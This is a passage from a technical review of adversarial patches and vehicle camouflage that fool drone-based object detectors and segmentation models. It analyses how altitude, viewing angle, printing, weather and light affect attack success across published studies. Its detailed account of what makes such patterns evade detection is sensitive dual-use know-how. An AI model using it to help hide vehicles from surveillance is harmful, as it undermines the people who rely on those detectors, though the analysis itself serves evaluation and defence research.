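The steep decline for SegFormer-B0 is not evidence of how detectors behave. Shrestha and colleagues tested four detectors with two versions of the patch, one restricted to colours their printer could reproduce and one with a wider set of colours. Across the eight combinations, the patch's largest advantage over its control was 2.6 percentage points. This came from the patch with more colours on a small version of YOLOv8, which missed 6.3 per cent of vehicles with the patch and 3.7 per cent with the control.

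RetinaNet did no worse, although the attack had full access to it. Shrestha and colleagues plotted its results against altitude, and the curves for the patch and the control were close together at every height. Because the patch barely worked at 20 metres, it had little success to lose by 60. Anyone who applied the segmentation curve to a detector would expect a danger at low altitude that the simulation didn't find, and would wrongly conclude that climbing removed it.

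This seems to contradict EVD4UAV, in which patches severely impaired detectors of the same families at 50 metres, but the two attacks differed in many ways. Sun and colleagues computed a separate patch for each detector and placed no limits on its colours, whereas Shrestha and colleagues designed a single printable patch to fool both a segmentation model and a detector. In another test by Shrestha and colleagues, on SegFormer-B0, the full set of printing constraints reduced the success rate of a 1.2-metre patch from 0.042 to 0.001. The two teams also trained their detectors on different images and measured success differently, so it isn't possible to say how much each difference contributes.

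At 50 metres, the simulated attack had almost no effect, but two of the three attacks in EVD4UAV were at their strongest. These results look less contradictory when the altitudes are converted into pixels. In the simulation, the two-metre patch spanned 50 pixels at about 28 metres, where it worked well against SegFormer-B0, and 30 pixels at about 47 metres, where it rarely worked. In EVD4UAV, the patches spanned 50 pixels at 50 metres and 30 at 90, and all three detectors recovered between those heights. The match may be partly chance, since the models and measures differ, but it shows why a safe altitude from one study can't be applied to another camera.

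### Patches that adapt to scale

An attacker who can't choose the drone's height would want a pattern that works at many heights. The usual method relies partly on expectation over transformation, whose simulated views can include changes of size. *AdvScene* (2026), a study of how one fixed patch performs across a scene, lists scaling among the standard transformations, along with rotation and brightness. It also describes a limitation, which is that the effect of a patch already in place depends on the viewing distance and the patch's size in the image.

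Several methods described as scale-adaptive deal with differences in the size of the objects themselves, not with changes in altitude. In *Scale-Adaptive Adversarial Patch Attack for Remote Sensing Image Aircraft Detection*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2021) matched the patch to the aircraft because aircraft vary greatly in size. They explain that a patch suited to a small aircraft has no effect on a large one, while a patch suited to a large aircraft would completely cover a small one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) describes a method that keeps the patch's area in a fixed ratio to the object's. Another method, Patch-Noobj, adjusts the patch's width and height to the size of the object, according to *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024).

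Keeping the ratio of patch size to vehicle size fixed helps when one design has to work on both a hatchback and a lorry. For a printed patch on a single car, that ratio already stays the same as the drone climbs, so fixing it doesn't help with altitude. The patch loses detail in the image as the drone climbs, and resizing can't restore it.

A pattern meant for many altitudes has to work both when it looks large and when it looks small. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) describes an early attempt, based on how the detector YOLOv3 searches for objects. YOLOv3 searches at three scales and reports an object if it finds one at any of them, so a pattern that fools the search for large objects may fail when the target is far away and looks small. The paper proposes a pattern whose centre works at short range and whose whole area works at long range. It reports high success from 6 to 25 metres, in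 tests that didn't involve drones. Searching at separate scales might also help explain YOLOv8's uneven results in EVD4UAV, though nobody has tested that.

Because of the sampling limit, Bagley and colleagues built their patches from larger areas of uniform colour, which should survive blurring better than fine texture. In a digital test on the person detector they had computed the patches for, their best patch cut average precision to 16 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for an established patch and 92 per cent for random noise. The coarser patches also did better at most distances in front of the camera. However, patterns with fewer than about 1,000 areas had little effect when software pasted them into images. The patches transferred to some other detectors in digital tests, but Bagley and colleagues judged the transfer results from their physical tests too poor to report.

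A camouflage that covers the whole vehicle depends less on fine detail than a patch does. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) reports tests of a camouflage called "grass" on a car in a computer-built 3D scene, with the camera at average heights of 12 to 30 metres above the car. The camouflage lowered the detectors' average precision at every height: from 0.22 to 0.03 at 12 metres, from 0.44 to 0.20 at 20 metres, from 0.35 to 0.05 at 24 metres and from 0.37 to 0.16 at 30 metres. Its effect did not steadily weaken with height, but the range of heights is narrow, and the detectors struggled with the car even without the camouflage.

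Two works from 2026 address changes in scale directly. In *The Vanishing-Truth Patch*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimised a single patch to stay effective as the object's size changes, and report a high success rate against three YOLO detectors on MAR20, a collection of aircraft images. Success on aircraft that appear at different sizes doesn't establish that one printed patch keeps working while a drone climbs above it. *VFACamou* (2026) describes camouflage clothing designed for the continuous changes in scale and viewpoint caused by a moving drone, and reports lower detection rates across eight detectors.

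*CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which attacks detectors that combine colour and infrared images, makes the strongest claim that a patch can work over a wide range of heights. Long, Jiang and colleagues argue that existing drone datasets show most vehicles at similar sizes, so patches computed from them don't adapt to other sizes. To correct this, they cropped existing images at several scales and collected more than 2,000 new pairs of colour and infrared images at varying distances. With these additions, the success rate in colour images rose from 55.9 to 69.2 per cent against YOLOv5 and from 51.6 to 63.0 per cent against YOLOv8. The new images also added different scenes and viewpoints, so the gain isn't due to scale alone. The rates are averages over the test set, so they don't show how much of the gain came from distant vehicles.

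Long and colleagues used drones to photograph printed patches, 1.2 metres wide, on car roofs. They state that two of their three patches remained effective up to 90 metres and the third up to 100. If so, climbing to 60 metres would not stop the attacks. But they report only these maximum distances, without a success rate or a control pattern at each distance, so a patch may have worked on nearly every pass at 20 metres but only occasionally at 90.

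The ranges are also hard to interpret without the ground sample distance. With the simulated camera from earlier in this section, a 1.2-metre patch would span only nine pixels at 90 metres, fewer than in any of the EVD4UAV tests in which a patch worked. Either the drones' cameras resolved much finer detail, as a zoom lens would allow, or these patches work even when very little detail is visible. One of the three patches also failed at close range, working only from 20 metres upwards, while the other two worked from 10.

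## How viewing angle changes an attack's success

A drone that passes to one side of a car photographs the car's roof at a slant. A patch on the roof then looks shorter and, if the drone keeps its altitude, smaller, because the car is further away. The nadir angle, θ, is the angle between the camera's line of sight and straight down, so 0° is directly overhead. In the simulation that Shrestha and colleagues used to study altitude, a roof patch hid vehicles from a segmentation model in 29 per cent of views from almost overhead but in none beyond 60°. The change in the patch's apparent shape and size may by itself explain much of that decline.

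### How a roof shrinks in the image

Take a square patch with sides of s metres on a flat roof, and a camera aimed at it from a slant range R, the straight-line distance from camera to object. The side that runs across the line of sight spans fs/R pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. The side that runs along the line of sight looks shorter by a factor of cos θ, an effect called foreshortening, and spans fs cos θ / R pixels. Multiplying the two gives the patch's area in the image:

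A = f²s² cos θ / R².

If the drone moves along an arc that keeps R constant, the area falls with cos θ and reaches half its overhead value at 60°. A drone that flies past at a constant altitude H also gets further away, because R = H / cos θ. Substituting this for R gives

A = f²s² cos³ θ / H².

At 60°, cos θ is one half, so the patch covers one eighth of the area it covers from overhead. The last column below uses the simulated camera from the previous section, whose focal length is 711 pixels.

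| Nadir angle | Area at fixed slant range | Area at fixed altitude | A 2 m patch from an altitude of 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% | 47 × 47 pixels |
| 20° | 94% | 83% | 45 × 42 pixels |
| 40° | 77% | 45% | 36 × 28 pixels |
| 60° | 50% | 12.5% | 24 × 12 pixels |
| 70° | 34% | 4% | 16 × 6 pixels |

A patch viewed at an angle loses more detail along the line of sight than across it. From 30 metres up and 60° off vertical, the camera records detail across the line of sight as coarsely as it would from 60 metres directly overhead, and detail along the line of sight as coarsely as from 120 metres. Stripes that run in one direction may therefore stay visible while the same stripes turned by 90° blur into grey.

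These formulas assume that the camera points at the car. If it points straight down and the car is near the edge of the frame, the camera sees some of the car's side, but the roof is still parallel to the sensor, so a lens without distortion records the patch at full size. Two tests at the same nadir angle can therefore differ if only one camera was tilted.

A slanted view also reveals parts of the vehicle that carry no pattern. If a delivery van is modelled as a box whose sides are as tall as its roof is wide, and is seen side on from a distance, the roof and the side take up equal areas in the image at 45°. At 60° the roof takes up only 37 per cent of the van's image, so even a patch covering the whole roof would leave the side, with its windows, doors and wheels, unpatterned.

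Obstacles also matter more when the drone views a car at a slant. A wall or parked lorry that leaves the car's roof visible from above can hide it from the side, and a pickup's cab can hide a patch on its cargo bed. This doesn't always help the defender, because an obstacle that covers part of the car also hides features the model needs to detect it.

### What the simulation found at each angle

The table below shows how often the version of the patch with printable colours succeeded against SegFormer-B0, the segmentation model Shrestha and colleagues used to compute the patch. The estimates in the last column come from a rough calculation explained after the table.

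| Nadir angle | Views in which the model found the clean vehicle | Attack success rate | Rate estimated from the patch's pixel area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 357 | 0.289 | 0.24 |
| 10–20° | 217 | 0.226 | 0.22 |
| 20–30° | 192 | 0.172 | 0.17 |
| 30–40° | 394 | 0.074 | 0.09 |
| 40–50° | 328 | 0.040 | 0.03 |
| 50–60° | 228 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| 60–70° | 80 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

The control decal's success rate stayed close to zero at every angle, so the decline comes from the patch's design losing its effect. But the camera's altitude ranged from 20 to 60 metres at every angle, so the slant range increased with the angle. At 60°, even a camera 20 metres up is 40 metres from the vehicle. The views also grew less like those the patch was made for, since Shrestha and colleagues had computed it only on views within 8° of overhead. These figures therefore combine the effects of training, foreshortening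 and distance.

The altitude results for the same patch and model give a rough check on how much of the angle's effect comes from the loss of pixels. By the area formula, the patch covers as many pixels when viewed from altitude H at angle θ as it does from directly overhead at H / (cos θ)^1.5. A view at 60° from 20 metres up is therefore equivalent to an overhead view from 57 metres. At about that height, the patch succeeded in less than 4 per cent of near-overhead views. The last column applies this conversion at the middle of each range of angles. The calculation assumes that the views were spread evenly between 20 and 60 metres, and that the patch never works from an equivalent height above 63 metres, the greatest height tested.

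The estimates start somewhat lower than the measured rates but otherwise follow them closely. Distance and foreshortening together could therefore produce nearly the whole decline, even if the patch had no particular weakness at unfamiliar angles. But this comparison can't rule out such a weakness. Shrestha and colleagues excluded views in which the roof filled fewer than 250 pixels, which removed many of the distant, slanted ones. The remaining slanted views were probably closer than was assumed in the estimates, so the patch should have done better in them than it did. Unfamiliar angles or the newly visible sides of the vehicle may explain the difference.

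Two further experiments would separate the causes. The first would change the angle while keeping the slant range fixed. The second would repeat the test with a patch computed on both slanted and overhead views.

The zero in the last row is also uncertain. Even if the 80 views were independent, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of nearly 4 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. They aren't independent, because the test set contains only three vehicles.

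Success also fell steadily with angle on the other segmentation models that the patch substantially affected. On UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T and SegFormer-B2, which the patch affected little, success stayed below 0.12 at every angle and showed no trend. The choice of model mattered more than a moderate change of angle. Within 8° of overhead, success ranged from 0.01 on one segmentation model to 0.88 on another, a larger difference than a 20° change of angle made on any single model.

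The four detectors showed no clear trend. The attack's success rates against them stayed between 0.00 and 0.11 at every angle, overlapping the rates for the control decal. Two of the detectors, FCOS and YOLOv8n, missed more vehicles beyond 55°. As with altitude, the SegFormer-B0 figures don't carry over to detectors.

### One pattern for many views

An attacker who can't choose the drone's angle can include slanted views in the calculation. The usual method is again expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues formalised in 2018, according to Shrestha and colleagues. Let v be one simulated view, with its own vehicle, angle, distance and light, and let s(p, v) be the model's score for the vehicle when pattern p appears in that view. The method looks for

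p* = arg min_p E_v[s(p, v)].

E_v is the average over the views, and p* is the pattern that makes this average as low as possible. The software can't render every possible view, so it uses a sample. For each sampled view, it fits the pattern to the roof, simulates the effects of printing and light, and calculates how a small change to the pattern would alter the score. Shrestha and colleagues took 3,000 such steps, each using one image from a set of 855 and newly sampled printing and lighting conditions. Their formula also includes penalties that keep the pattern printable.

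Optimizing a pattern for the average across several views makes it less effective from individual views, because a change that helps the attack from one angle can hurt it from another. In an invented example, darkening one part of a pattern lowers the score by 0.03 from overhead but raises it by 0.02 from 40°. A pattern designed only for the overhead view would get the full 0.03 reduction, but the average across both views, weighted equally, falls by only 0.005.

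A good average can also conceal an angle at which the pattern fails. For example, if half the views are from overhead and half are from 50°, a pattern that hides a car in 80 per cent of the overhead views and none of the others averages 40 per cent. Expectation over transformation also prepares a pattern only for the kinds of view in the sample. The patch in the simulation was made with this method, but all its sampled angles lay within 8° of overhead, so using the method doesn't by itself show that a patch works in slanted views.

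The comparison on 24 near-overhead views, described in the first section, shows the downside of this compromise. The full results from Shrestha and colleagues also include each patch's success rate and its effect on the pixels beneath it. The last two columns give shares of all the vehicle's pixels.

| Patch | Attack success rate | Vehicle pixels removed under the patch | Vehicle pixels removed outside it |
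|---|---|---|---|
| One for all views, printable | 0.417 | 25.2% | 3.0% |
| One for all views, no limits | 0.583 | 34.1% | 6.5% |
| Fitted to one frame, printable | 1.000 | 48.0% | 26.2% |
| Fitted to one frame, no limits | 1.000 | 48.4% | 47.0% |

With no limits on its colours or detail, a patch fitted to one frame made the model miss about 95 per cent of the vehicle. It removed at least 38.6 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside its own area in all 24 views. The patches that served all views mostly affected the pixels they covered. The fairest comparison is between the two patches without limits, because neither calculation simulated printing, while the printable patch for all views also had to allow for it.

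The gap comes from using one pattern for many different images, not from testing it on unfamiliar vehicles. When Shrestha and colleagues tested a similar unlimited patch on its own training images, it still removed only 3.3 per cent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch, compared with 2.2 per cent on new vehicles. Trying several other ways of scoring the attack during the calculation didn't improve the result. All 24 views were close to overhead, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of covering slanted views too, which would probably weaken the patch further.

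### The 2023 patch for drone views

*Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas, 2023) was an earlier attempt to design a patch that works against a moving drone. Its first author is not the Shrestha who led the simulation. The researchers objected that previous work on aerial patches had relied mostly on satellite images, which don't show the range of angles and distances from which a drone's camera views objects.

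The researchers computed patches on photographs from VisDrone and pasted each one onto the objects in the images. They rotated the patch by up to 20° either way and scaled it to 30 per cent of the box around the object to imitate changes of view. They also varied its contrast, brightness and noise.

These changes reproduce only part of what a drone sees. Rotating a square patch within the image keeps its shape and area, which imitates a drone turning about its vertical axis above the car or a car parked at a different heading. When a drone moves off to one side at a constant altitude, the patch looks shorter in one direction and loses seven eighths of its area in the image by 60° from vertical. Many VisDrone photographs show cars at a slant, but the patches pasted onto them look as if they face the camera. Scaling a patch to the object's bounding box also keeps it large at angles where a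 real roof patch would nearly disappear.

In digital tests on a small version of the detector YOLOv5, the patch reduced mAP for cars from 0.87 to 0.27. A patch of random noise reduced it only to 0.70, so most of the loss came from the patch's design. The patch hid 78 per cent of the cars that the detector had found without it, but only 41 per cent when it was scaled to 20 per cent of the box instead of 30.

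Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas didn't report success by angle, but a slanted view would probably reduce it much as shrinking the patch did, because a roof patch covers a smaller share of the car's image as the drone moves off to the side. The 78 per cent figure for patches that always face the camera is therefore likely to be too high for patches on real roofs. The researchers also removed objects smaller than 0.05 per cent of the image, which excluded the distant cars that appear in many slanted views.

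### Camouflage over the whole car

Full-surface camouflage covers the car's body with a computed pattern, so that part of the pattern faces the camera from almost any direction. Researchers compute it using a three-dimensional model of the car and a differentiable renderer, software that draws the car from any viewpoint and calculates how each point on its surface affects the detector's score. They can then average the pattern's effect over directions as well as distances. An attacker has to repaint or wrap the whole vehicle, which is harder to do and to undo than placing a flat patch on the roof.

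Covering the whole car with camouflage doesn't account for changes in viewing angle if the method ignores the car's shape. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a method that repaints vehicles in ordinary photographs to match their surroundings. The paper lists modeling changes of viewpoint as an advantage of three-dimensional approaches that its own method lacks.

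In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several three-dimensional camouflages in a driving simulator. They placed the camera in 36 compass directions, at distances of 5 to 40 metres and at elevations from 0° to 50° above the horizontal. The highest elevation, 50°, is a nadir angle of 40°. Their tests therefore include no view from nearly overhead, and cover only angles at which the simulated roof patch had already lost most of its effect.

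All the camouflages were fairly successful when the camera faced the front or rear of the car or looked down on it from the highest elevation. Most of the earlier ones became much less effective from the side, near ground level. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to calculations that concentrate the effect in compact areas such as the front and rear, leaving little on the large side panels. Their own design lost the least effectiveness. While computing it, they blanked out random blocks of the pattern at each step so that the result couldn't depend on a few areas. They also computed it against four detectors at once, so the blanking may explain only part of its advantage.

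The weakness at ground level matters less for a drone than for a roadside camera. A drone 20 metres up and 40 metres to one side of a car looks down on it from an elevation of about 27° and sees both the roof and the side. The results suggest that full-surface camouflage can work at such angles, where a roof patch covers few pixels in the image. However, the two kinds of attack can't be compared directly from these results, because the models, distances and measures of success all differ.

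The previous section described a 2025 result for aerial views, in which the "grass" camouflage in *ComplicitSplat* reduced detection at every height tested between 12 and 30 metres. Those figures don't isolate the effect of angle. The camouflage clothing in *VFACamou* relies on the same kind of calculation, over many simulated drone positions.

Most of these tests use separate images from fixed positions. In *ALLUDE*, Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) simulated a camera moving along five paths. They tested surface patterns computed for ten types of object, including cars, buses, traffic lights and fire hydrants. They excluded 14 of the 100 combinations of object, path, weather, detector and method because the detector couldn't find the object even without an attack. They counted an attack as successful if it brought mAP below 0.5.

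A fixed camera looking down on the object was the easiest to fool, with attacks succeeding in 78 per cent of combinations. A flyover, in which the angle and distance both changed, was the hardest, at 20 per cent. The success rate was 65 per cent for a tight circle around the object and 45 per cent for a wide one. Phute and colleagues conclude that attacks become harder as the range of angles and distances grows. But the rate for a fixed camera in front of the object was only 41 per cent, lower than for either circle, so the range of views can't be the only factor. Each rate is also based on roughly 17 combinations with a mixture of objects, and the type of object affected success more than the camera path did.

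A second experiment used one car and one detector, DETR. It compared three published camouflages (CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA), a pattern that Phute and colleagues computed against DETR, and a random pattern as a control. The table gives mAP for the car at noon in clear weather.

| Surface of the car | Fixed, elevated | Fixed, in front | Flyover | Tight circle | Wide circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
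| Random pattern | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Phute and colleagues' pattern | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

Two of the camouflages hid the car completely from the fixed, elevated camera, but none did so from a moving one. On the flyover path, the random pattern lowered mAP to 0.64, further than three of the four computed camouflages did, so the effect of those three on that path is not evidence that their designs worked. Only RAUCA did better than the random pattern on all five paths.

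The comparison puts the published camouflages at a disadvantage, because other teams had computed them for other detectors and Phute and colleagues had to refit them to this car's digital surface. Their own pattern had neither problem, yet it hid the car completely from one fixed position and had almost no effect when the camera moved in a wide circle. A perfect result from a fixed position is therefore a poor predictor of how well a camouflage works when a drone flies past.

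### Does perspective help the attacker?

Sharifi and colleagues claim that perspective distortion strengthens physical attacks, but they cite no source. They also state that printed patches reach success rates above 80 per cent when the calculation allows for altitude, angle and light. They cite two studies for that figure. In one of them, Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023) reported success rates of up to 80 per cent in digital tests and left physical tests for later work.

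The measurements for roof patches don't support the claim about perspective. SegFormer-B0's results contradict it, and the detectors showed no clear change with angle. The moving-camera tests don't isolate perspective, but they also show no sign that a changing view strengthens an attack.

For RetinaNet, the detector used to compute the simulated patch, the patch's advantage over an ordinary control decal shrank from 0.6 percentage points at 15° to 0.1 at 65°. With the patch on the roof, RetinaNet missed 3.2 per cent of vehicles at 15° and 5.5 per cent at 65°, compared with 2.6 and 5.4 per cent with the control decal. Someone who saw only the patch results could conclude that a slanted view made the patch about 70 per cent more effective. But vehicles with either the patch or the control decal were easier to miss at 65°, probably because they looked smaller and their scores were closer to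 the threshold.

The claim might still hold for a pattern computed for slanted views, which Shrestha and colleagues didn't test. At a constant altitude, such a pattern would have to work better at 60° than from overhead, with only an eighth of the pixels. A pattern on a surface that faces the drone at that angle, such as the side of a van, would lose much less area to foreshortening, but the attack would then benefit from the pattern's position rather than its distortion.

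## How light, weather and the camera change an attack's success

Daylight, air, lens and camera software all alter a printed patch's colours before the vision model receives them. In the simulation behind the altitude and angle results, time of day mattered much less than altitude or viewing angle. The same roof patch hid vehicles from a segmentation model in 17 per cent of views in the morning and 11 per cent in the evening. But the simulation used only sharp images in clear weather, so it left out fog, darkness and motion blur, the conditions most likely to spoil a pattern.

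### From the surface to the pixel

For one colour channel, the brightness that a camera records at a pixel is roughly

I = k(τLρ + h).

L is the light falling on the surface, and ρ is the share of it that the surface reflects. The air transmits a share τ of the reflected light to the camera and scatters stray light, h, into the line of sight. The factor k depends on the exposure. The patch's inks determine only ρ. The other quantities vary from flight to flight and usually affect how both the patch and the car look in the image.

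Matte paper scatters light in all directions, so its colours look similar from most angles. A glossy surface also mirrors the sky or the sun, which adds nearly white light to every ink and reduces the differences between them. If the sun is 40° from vertical, a flat roof reflects glare towards a drone at a nadir angle of 40° on the side of the car opposite the sun. Car paint and windows also produce glare, which can hide features of the car as well as the pattern. A shadow across the roof adds an edge to the pattern. It also tints the shaded part blue, because most of the light there comes from the sky.

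Haze has little effect at the heights where small drones fly, but fog can have a large one. A standard approximation for the fraction of light that reaches the camera is τ = exp(−3.9d/V), where d is the distance to the camera and V is the visibility. With 10 kilometres of visibility, a drone 60 metres overhead loses about 2 per cent of the light from a car's roof. In fog with 200 metres of visibility it loses 69 per cent, and at 60° from vertical, where the path is twice as long, it loses 90 per cent. The fog also adds grey light, which reduces contrast. If one ink reflects 60 per cent of the light and another 20 per cent, the ratio between them falls from 3 to about 1.3 when seen from overhead through that fog, assuming the fog is as bright as a surface that reflects half the light. The contrast between the car and the road falls in the same way, so fog weakens both the pattern and the evidence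 that a car is there.

Automatic exposure adjusts k to keep the frame from being too dark or too bright. This cancels much of an even change in daylight, since doubling k doubles every pixel value and preserves the ratios between the inks. The correction fails at the sensor's upper limit, where two pale colours both become pure white. That can happen to a pale patch or a white car when dark asphalt fills most of the frame, because the camera then lengthens its exposure.

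White balance multiplies the red, green and blue channels by separate factors so that neutral surfaces look grey. Many cameras estimate these factors from the frame, so the same patch can look slightly different beside grass than beside concrete. A single set of factors also can't correct both the sunlit and shaded parts of a roof.

In dim light, noise hides small differences in brightness. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies randomly by about √N. With 10,000 photons, a 10 per cent difference between two inks is 1,000 photons, ten times the noise. With 100 photons, the difference is ten photons, about the same as the noise. Averaging over a block of 36 pixels cuts the noise to a sixth, so large areas of colour and the outline of a car stay visible after fine texture has disappeared.

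Dim light also requires longer exposures, which cause motion blur. A drone flying at 10 metres a second moves 2 centimetres during an exposure of 1/500 of a second, which is less than half a pixel for the simulated camera at 30 metres. An exposure of 1/50 of a second smears the scene by 20 centimetres, or almost five pixels. At 60 metres, the same smear spans half as many pixels. The blur runs only along the direction of flight, so it merges stripes that cross that direction but not stripes parallel to it. A hovering drone can also blur the image by rotating. With the same camera, a turn of 10° a second shifts the image by 2.5 pixels during 1/50 of a second, whatever the altitude.

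Noise and blur should usually damage a finely detailed adversarial pattern before they make the detector miss the car, unless the car's confidence score was already close to the detection threshold.

### Morning, midday and evening

Shrestha and colleagues rendered their September 2026 simulation at three fixed times of day. Against SegFormer-B0, the patch with printable colours had a success rate of 0.174 in the morning (367 views), 0.118 at midday (1,036 views) and 0.108 in the evening (397 views). The control decal almost never succeeded.

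The researchers infer that viewing geometry mattered more than light over the range they sampled, but they had prepared the patch much better for changes in light. At every step of the calculation used to design it, they varied the simulated light, the gloss of the surface and the response of the inks, but they used only views from almost directly overhead. A patch designed this way would be expected to tolerate changes in light and work less well at slanted angles.

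The difference between midday and evening is small enough to be chance. The morning rate is higher by more than chance would usually produce if the views were independent, but they may not be, because they show only three vehicles. The rates also combine all angles and altitudes, so differences in the mix of views could affect them. In near-overhead views, attacks succeeded 69 per cent of the time from below 30 metres and less than 4 per cent of the time from above 50 metres. If the morning set had nine percentage points more of these low views and nine fewer of the high ones, that alone would raise its success rate by about six percentage points, roughly the gap between morning and midday.

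These three clear-weather settings include neither an overcast sky nor night, so even a precise result for them would be weak evidence about light in general. In a real evening, the angle of sunlight changes, but the camera can also need longer exposures and produce noisier images. Testing the same views under a wider range of light, with a realistic camera, would allow a fairer comparison of light with altitude and angle.

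### What printing does to the colours

Printing changes a patch's colours before daylight affects them. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared each result with the colour they had requested. The printed colours were about 46 per cent less saturated on average, with a mean chroma (distance from grey) of 32.7 instead of 60.1.

The researchers measured how much this limit weakens an attack by comparing patches in printable colours with patches in an evenly spaced set of digital colours, keeping 17 other settings identical. They computed each kind three times from different random starting points. The table shows average success rates for the models on which the two sets of results were clearly separate.

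| Attacked model | Digital colours | Printable colours |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 0.655 | 0.775 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.106 | 0.147 |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| CLIPSeg, prompt "a car" | 0.553 | 0.434 |
| CLIPSeg, prompt "a parked car" | 0.536 | 0.414 |
| FCOS | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.062 | 0.044 |

The duller colours made the attack stronger against the first three models, all segmentation models with a fixed set of classes. They made it weaker against two detectors and CLIPSeg, a model that takes its class as a text prompt, and made no clear difference against five other models. Limiting an attack to printable colours therefore doesn't consistently weaken it, at least when the attacker knows the printer's limits in advance.

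That condition matters because both kinds of patch were tested digitally. Half the colours in the patch made from digital colours differed from the nearest printable colour by at least 8 units on a standard scale, where a difference of about one unit is barely noticeable. The comparison doesn't measure how much less successful that patch would be if printed. It also doesn't contradict the sharp fall in success under the full set of printing constraints, which restrict detail and design as well as colour.

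Shrestha and colleagues tested eleven more patches against SegFormer-B0 and found no support for a natural explanation of the stronger results, that muted colours steer the calculation towards simpler patterns that survive at a distance. Raising the palette's chroma from 32.8 to 58.6 changed the success rate only from 0.151 to 0.142, while halving it lowered the rate to 0.103. Varying the number of inks from three to 32 showed no trend either. The choice of hues made the largest difference. Three palettes with random hues, but the same number of colours and nearly the same lightness and chroma, scored 0.035, 0.113 and 0.136.

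Sunlight, shade and white balance also shift hues, so they might affect how well a finished patch works. The researchers did not test this, because they computed a new pattern for each palette instead of shifting the hues of an existing one. They also computed only one patch per palette, and repeat runs with the same palette typically differed by about 0.02.

### Patches computed with simulated weather

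An attacker who expects bad weather can account for it when computing the patch. Woo and Lee computed one set of patches with changes in geometry, brightness and contrast, and another set with weather effects as well. For the second set, software chose one of seven options at random for each image: brighter, darker, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours or no change. It added the effect after pasting in the patch, so the effect altered both the patch and its surroundings. Woo and Lee tested every patch on ordinary images and on images with the same kinds of weather.

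The table compares patches on a car's roof, in strips around the car and in strips along its two sides. A lower mAP or a larger fall in objectness means a stronger attack. All figures are percentages.

| Position and type of pattern | mAP, ordinary images | mAP, weather | Fall in objectness, ordinary images | Fall in objectness, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 56.22 | 34.15 | – | – |
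| Roof, random | 20.01 | 16.48 | 29.06 | 34.75 |
| Roof, computed without weather | 5.98 | 7.07 | 72.59 | 64.09 |
| Roof, computed with weather | 4.10 | 6.38 | 53.76 | 54.44 |
| Around, random | 27.28 | 18.01 | 20.65 | 10.73 |
| Around, computed without weather | 7.46 | 9.52 | 85.51 | 78.02 |
| Around, computed with weather | 4.93 | 6.57 | 79.37 | 71.80 |
| Sides, random | 39.65 | 28.86 | 15.66 | 28.49 |
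| Sides, computed without weather | 10.85 | 13.50 | 67.43 | 62.43 |
| Sides, computed with weather | 5.54 | 12.28 | 66.46 | 59.36 |

Woo and Lee conclude that computing patches with simulated weather doesn't improve them and may weaken them, but their results depend on the measure. In all six pairings, the patch computed without weather lowered objectness scores more, but the patch computed with weather lowered mAP more. On the roof, for example, the patch computed with weather reduced mAP to 4.10 per cent on ordinary images, compared with 5.98 per cent for the other patch.

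The two measures can disagree because objectness reduction depends on how far the scores of detected cars fall, while mAP also depends on how those scores rank against false detections. In a hypothetical example, one patch lowers a car's score from 0.90 to 0.30, but no false box scores above 0.20, so the car still ranks first. Another patch lowers the car's score only to 0.40 but also causes a false box with a score of 0.50, which ranks above the car. The second patch therefore lowers mAP more, even though it reduces objectness less. Woo and Lee don't report the number of false boxes, which would help show whether this happened.

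They favour objectness because the patches were designed to lower it. An operator cares more about whether the detector finds the cars, and mAP is closer to that, although neither is a direct count of missed cars. Some of the differences are also small, and without repeat runs we can't tell how much they would vary by chance.

The same table shows a clearer effect of weather at the time of the attack. Simulated weather lowered mAP when the car had no pattern and with all three random patterns, but raised it slightly with all six optimised patches, so it weakened those patches' effect more than it hid the cars. For roof patches computed without weather, the advantage over a random pattern shrank from 14 percentage points to 9. This fits the expectation that blur and haze spoil a pattern's design. The attack remained severe, though, with mAP no higher than 13.50 per cent for any optimised patch.

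### Bad weather and darkness without an attacker

In Woo and Lee's test, simulated weather alone cut the detector's mAP by about two fifths. That figure is an average over mild and severe changes, including autumn colours and unaltered images, so it doesn't give the loss from fog or rain separately. Software fog also only approximates real fog. In this test it was made of pale circles and blur, and its density didn't depend on the distance between the camera and the car.

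*A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) compared detectors on aerial and satellite images with added fog, rain and snow. YOLOv5, YOLOv3 and a detector based on Swin Transformer took the first three places in each kind of weather, as they did on clean images. But when one type of patch was placed outside the target, Faster R-CNN was the most robust detector and none of those three was in the top five. A detector that works well in fog therefore isn't necessarily a good choice against patches. The rankings don't show how much accuracy each detector lost.

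Real darkness is harder to imitate. Direct sunlight provides roughly 100,000 lux and a lit street at night perhaps 10, so the camera receives about one ten-thousandth of the light. An exposure that takes 1/2,000 of a second in sunlight would take five seconds on the street. A moving drone can't use such a long exposure, so the camera amplifies a weak signal together with its noise. Woo and Lee darkened daytime images only by scaling their lightness, without adding this noise or the blur from longer exposures, so their darkening test is a poor guide to detection at night.

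### What a thermal camera changes

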